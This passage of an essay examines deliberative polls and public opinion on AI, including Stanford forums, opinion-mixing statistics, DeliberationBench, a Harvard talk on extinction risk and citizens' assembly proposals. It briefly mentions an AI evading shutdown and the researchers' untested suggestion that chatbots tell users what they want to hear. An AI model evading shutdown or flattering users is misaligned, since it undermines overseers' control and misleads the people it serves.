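An earlier poll, which also had a control group, had a similar result. According to a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, participants considered whether public authorities should use AI to decide where refugees settle, run a welfare-to-work programme and help with parole. They were more supportive of using AI after learning about the three cases. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban cite previous research showing that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI, and examine which groups shift most.

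Participants in these polls learned about particular uses of AI, many of which sound less strange once explained, so the results don't show that information in general makes people optimistic about AI. A briefing on how an AI might evade shutdown would give them different facts to think about.

The lab's most recent company project, the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, concerned AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. It brought together 503 people from the United States and India, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before completing an action. They also preferred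 agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

The lab's announcement describes these results without numbers and mentions no control group, so a reader can't tell how much participants' opinions changed. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more companies would join a 2026 forum with a wider scope.

### Who sets the questions

To guard against bias in the forum on agents, the lab had academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, check the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Some of them also served on the expert panels. These checks make it harder for a company to slant the arguments, but it can still influence which questions people discuss.

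DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* criticizes AI companies' public consultations in general because the companies set the agenda, key questions are often left out, and the results aren't binding. It also objects that some exercises have screened out people who know nothing about AI, which defeats much of the purpose of a random sample.

A control group doesn't correct for the choice of questions, because the controls answer the same ones. A poll could perfectly measure how deliberation changes people's views on whether a chatbot should remember their conversations without showing whether they want companies to build more powerful systems. Meta's questions were reasonable for a company that makes chatbots, but Meta could adopt either answer to them without changing its business very much.

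### Moving without converging

A change in the average doesn't show whether people now agree more. The table uses invented answers from four people to separate the possibilities.

| | Before | Everyone moves up one point | Everyone moves halfway to the middle | People change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Cara | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Dev | 9 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
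| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kendall's τ | | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

When everyone moves up a point, the average changes but people disagree as much as before. The two columns on the right contain the same four answers, so they have the same average and spread. But in the first, each person has only moderated their view, while in the second, Cara has gone from supporter to sceptic and Ben from sceptic to supporter. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing".

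They measure it with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of people:

τ = (pairs in the same order as before − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs.

In the last column, four of the six pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so τ is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33. A τ of 1 means that the order is unchanged, however far the whole group has moved. Goyal and colleagues argue that an unchanged order could reflect conformity or drift, while reshuffling suggests that people reconsidered the question.

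In the 2023 chatbot poll, the median τ was 0.327 for deliberators and 0.385 for controls, and deliberators had the lower τ on 41 of 44 questions. In the 2022 poll on virtual reality, the medians were 0.248 and 0.296, and deliberators had the lower τ on 69 of 71 questions.

The effect of deliberation is also smaller than it sounds. In the chatbot poll, a τ of 0.327 means that about 34 pairs in 100 ended up in reverse order among people who deliberated, and a τ of 0.385 means that about 31 in 100 did among people who only filled out the same questionnaire twice. Deliberation therefore added about three reversed pairs in every hundred. Many people's opinions on how chatbots should cite sources are evidently not very stable, even without deliberation.

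Those three pairs could reflect people reconsidering their views, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, or answering more haphazardly because they had heard many new arguments in a short time. Haphazard answers would usually spread opinions out. In the chatbot poll, the spread shrank by a median of 9.3% among deliberators and 5.8% among controls, which counts against haphazard answering. In the 2022 poll, it shrank less among deliberators (4.0%) than among controls (6.8%), so haphazard answering remains possible there.

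The chatbot poll is modest evidence that deliberation brings opinions closer together. Opinions converged more with deliberation than without it, but more than half of the convergence would probably have happened anyway. On four of the 44 questions, opinions moved further apart. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation, about half of which reported an increase in polarisation and half a decrease.

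### What was said in the room

To find out why opinions change, Goyal and colleagues studied a third poll, from 2021, in which 617 people from American colleges discussed political reform, climate and the economy. It had no control group, but the researchers could compare what people said in each discussion group with how that group's answers changed. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements for whether each supported the proposal, whether it gave an example or anecdote, and whether it added anything new.

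Groups moved towards the side they heard most. Where the average statement was half a point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's opinion rose by about 0.8 points out of 10. People who had said nothing on that topic also moved, though somewhat less. The link was stronger when speakers supported their position with examples, and new ideas made no detectable difference.

The participants had already read the briefing, so some may have changed their minds before they spoke, and the discussion may not have caused the shift. The measure of good reasoning is also generous because it counts anecdotes. That matters for catastrophic risk, where there are vivid stories but no past cases to draw on. If a similar group discussed extinction, the side with the better stories might have an advantage that had little to do with the evidence.

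### Chatbots against deliberation

Far more people will discuss politics with a chatbot than will take part in a deliberative poll. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether chatbots and deliberative polls change people's minds in the same direction. It used 65 proposals from four polls the Stanford lab held between 2019 and 2023. Six of the 12 topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

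They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each of them one topic and one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The average conversation on a policy topic lasted ten minutes. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation. These chatbots talked to one person at a time, unlike the AI mediators that write statements for a group.

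Across the proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. The correlation was significant for the political questions and for the questions about chatbots. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so it came from discussing the issue and not just from using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects, although people liked some much more than others.

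The chatbots moved people's views roughly as deliberation does, but they did not bring people closer together. The standard deviation of answers fell by an average of 0.13 points in the deliberative polls and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points after the chatbot conversations. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but stayed about the same after the chatbot conversations (+0.03).

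Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. Another possible reason for the difference is that deliberators all heard the same experts and had to listen to people who disagreed with them, whereas each chatbot user had a private conversation that followed their own interests. The contrast is also a little less certain than it looks, because the rise in spread was not significantly larger than the change among the people who talked about travel, and some of the fall in the polls probably came from asking people twice.

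Hewitt and colleagues go further and argue, cautiously, that influence resembling a deliberative poll's is good influence. They point out that experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing, that polls go out of date, and that a chatbot might sometimes give better information than the poll did. They advise against training models to match the results. Polls on AI will probably go out of date fastest.

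### An evening at Harvard

None of these polls measured beliefs about extinction. A survey at Harvard University did, though it had no control group. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

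About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed surveys both before and after it. Respondents chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. The question came from the survey in which AI researchers' median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers.

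The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which overstates the change because a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole band. With each band counted at its midpoint, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same band both times, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
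|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had never heard the arguments before. The drop among the experts is two people out of ten, which could easily be chance, but the trend across the whole table is fairly clear.

The audience's estimates shifted overall. The four groups had started with similar estimates, but afterwards the people who knew least tended to give the highest ones, and their confidence in their answers also rose the most.

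At Meta's forum, too, the people who had known little about AI changed their views most, but there they became more positive about it. Newcomers seem to move towards whatever they have just heard, which is reasonable up to a point, since the arguments are new evidence to them. This also helps to explain why eight weeks of discussion hardly moved the forecasters in the 2023 project, most of whom had heard the main arguments before.

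The lack of a control group matters less here than in a poll lasting several weeks, because there was almost no time for news to change people's views. Random changes of mind are also an unlikely explanation, since the average began near the middle of the scale, so chance would have moved about as many people down as up. Kestin and Soares calculate that the shifts are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting hypothesis as if people were equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that the evening changed people's answers, but not that the new answers are more accurate.

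Comparing Soares with a different speaker would have been more useful. If LeCun had given the talk to half of the audience in another room, we could tell whether people were responding to the strength of the case or to the speaker. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had come to hear, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, whose talk the survey tested, also helped to write the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including that people who go to an event with that title are not typical. They did not survey the audience again, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted.

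Answers to another of their questions varied widely depending on who was asked. Before the event, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 96% agreed afterwards. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, about 40% did. The gap between the two Harvard groups is many times larger than any change in the audience's answers after the talk.

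### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio, who had argued on Facebook in 2019, debated again in June 2023 at the Munk Debates in Toronto. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and a few percentage points fewer agreed afterward. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

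The swing was small enough to have happened without persuasion. If one person in ten on each side switched for no particular reason, perhaps because they were unsure to begin with, the larger side would lose more people than it gained, and support would fall from 67% to about 64%. Scoring a debate by the change in votes therefore slightly favours whichever side starts out less popular. A control group that voted twice without hearing the debate would have shown how much of the swing was noise.

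The motion also did not define "existential threat" or set a time frame, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could reasonably vote either way. The vote is therefore a poor measure of whether voters' probability estimates converged, and the organisers did not ask about reasons or policies.

### Has anyone asked the public about catastrophe?

No deliberative poll or citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the public appears to have had the risk of an AI catastrophe as its main question. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people meet, usually over several weekends, and agree on recommendations.

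In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents to a national survey of Americans about concerns that bad actors could use powerful AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons systems. Respondents read the material and answered individually, without discussion. In Snohomish County, Washington, by contrast, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss how the county government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

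The AI companies' other experiments were about how their products should behave. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* lists several. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users what they wanted from AI. They had chosen to use the product, so they were not a sample of the public, and they did not deliberate with one another.

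Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants to go much further. Under Landemore's plan, the companies would first consult people around the world through their chatbots, which could produce a draft statement within months. Live online deliberation would then improve the draft, and national assemblies would eventually feed into a global one. Landemore accepts that chatbot users are unrepresentative and that the models summarising their views tend to flatten moral differences between societies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace at which the most powerful systems develop.

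These are still proposals. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, but its first subject would be climate.

It isn't obvious what a random sample of people could add to a question that has divided forecasters and AI researchers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society is prepared to bear and for what benefits, and to judging afterwards whether institutions kept within those limits. It considers them badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge.

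This corresponds to a gap in the expert formats that Bengio had pointed out on Facebook. More expertise can't settle how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable, and the people who would bear the risk have as good a claim to decide that as anyone. Asking them for a probability of extinction would be less useful, since the public's answers changed enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the question differently.

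The briefing would be the hardest part. In a poll on taxes, the organisers can give each side equal space and few people will object. On AI catastrophe, the estimates of superforecasters and worried specialists differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and equal space would seem alarmist to one side and complacent to the other. The polls and the Harvard event suggest that the balance of the briefing would affect newcomers most, and most people in a random sample of the public would be newcomers.
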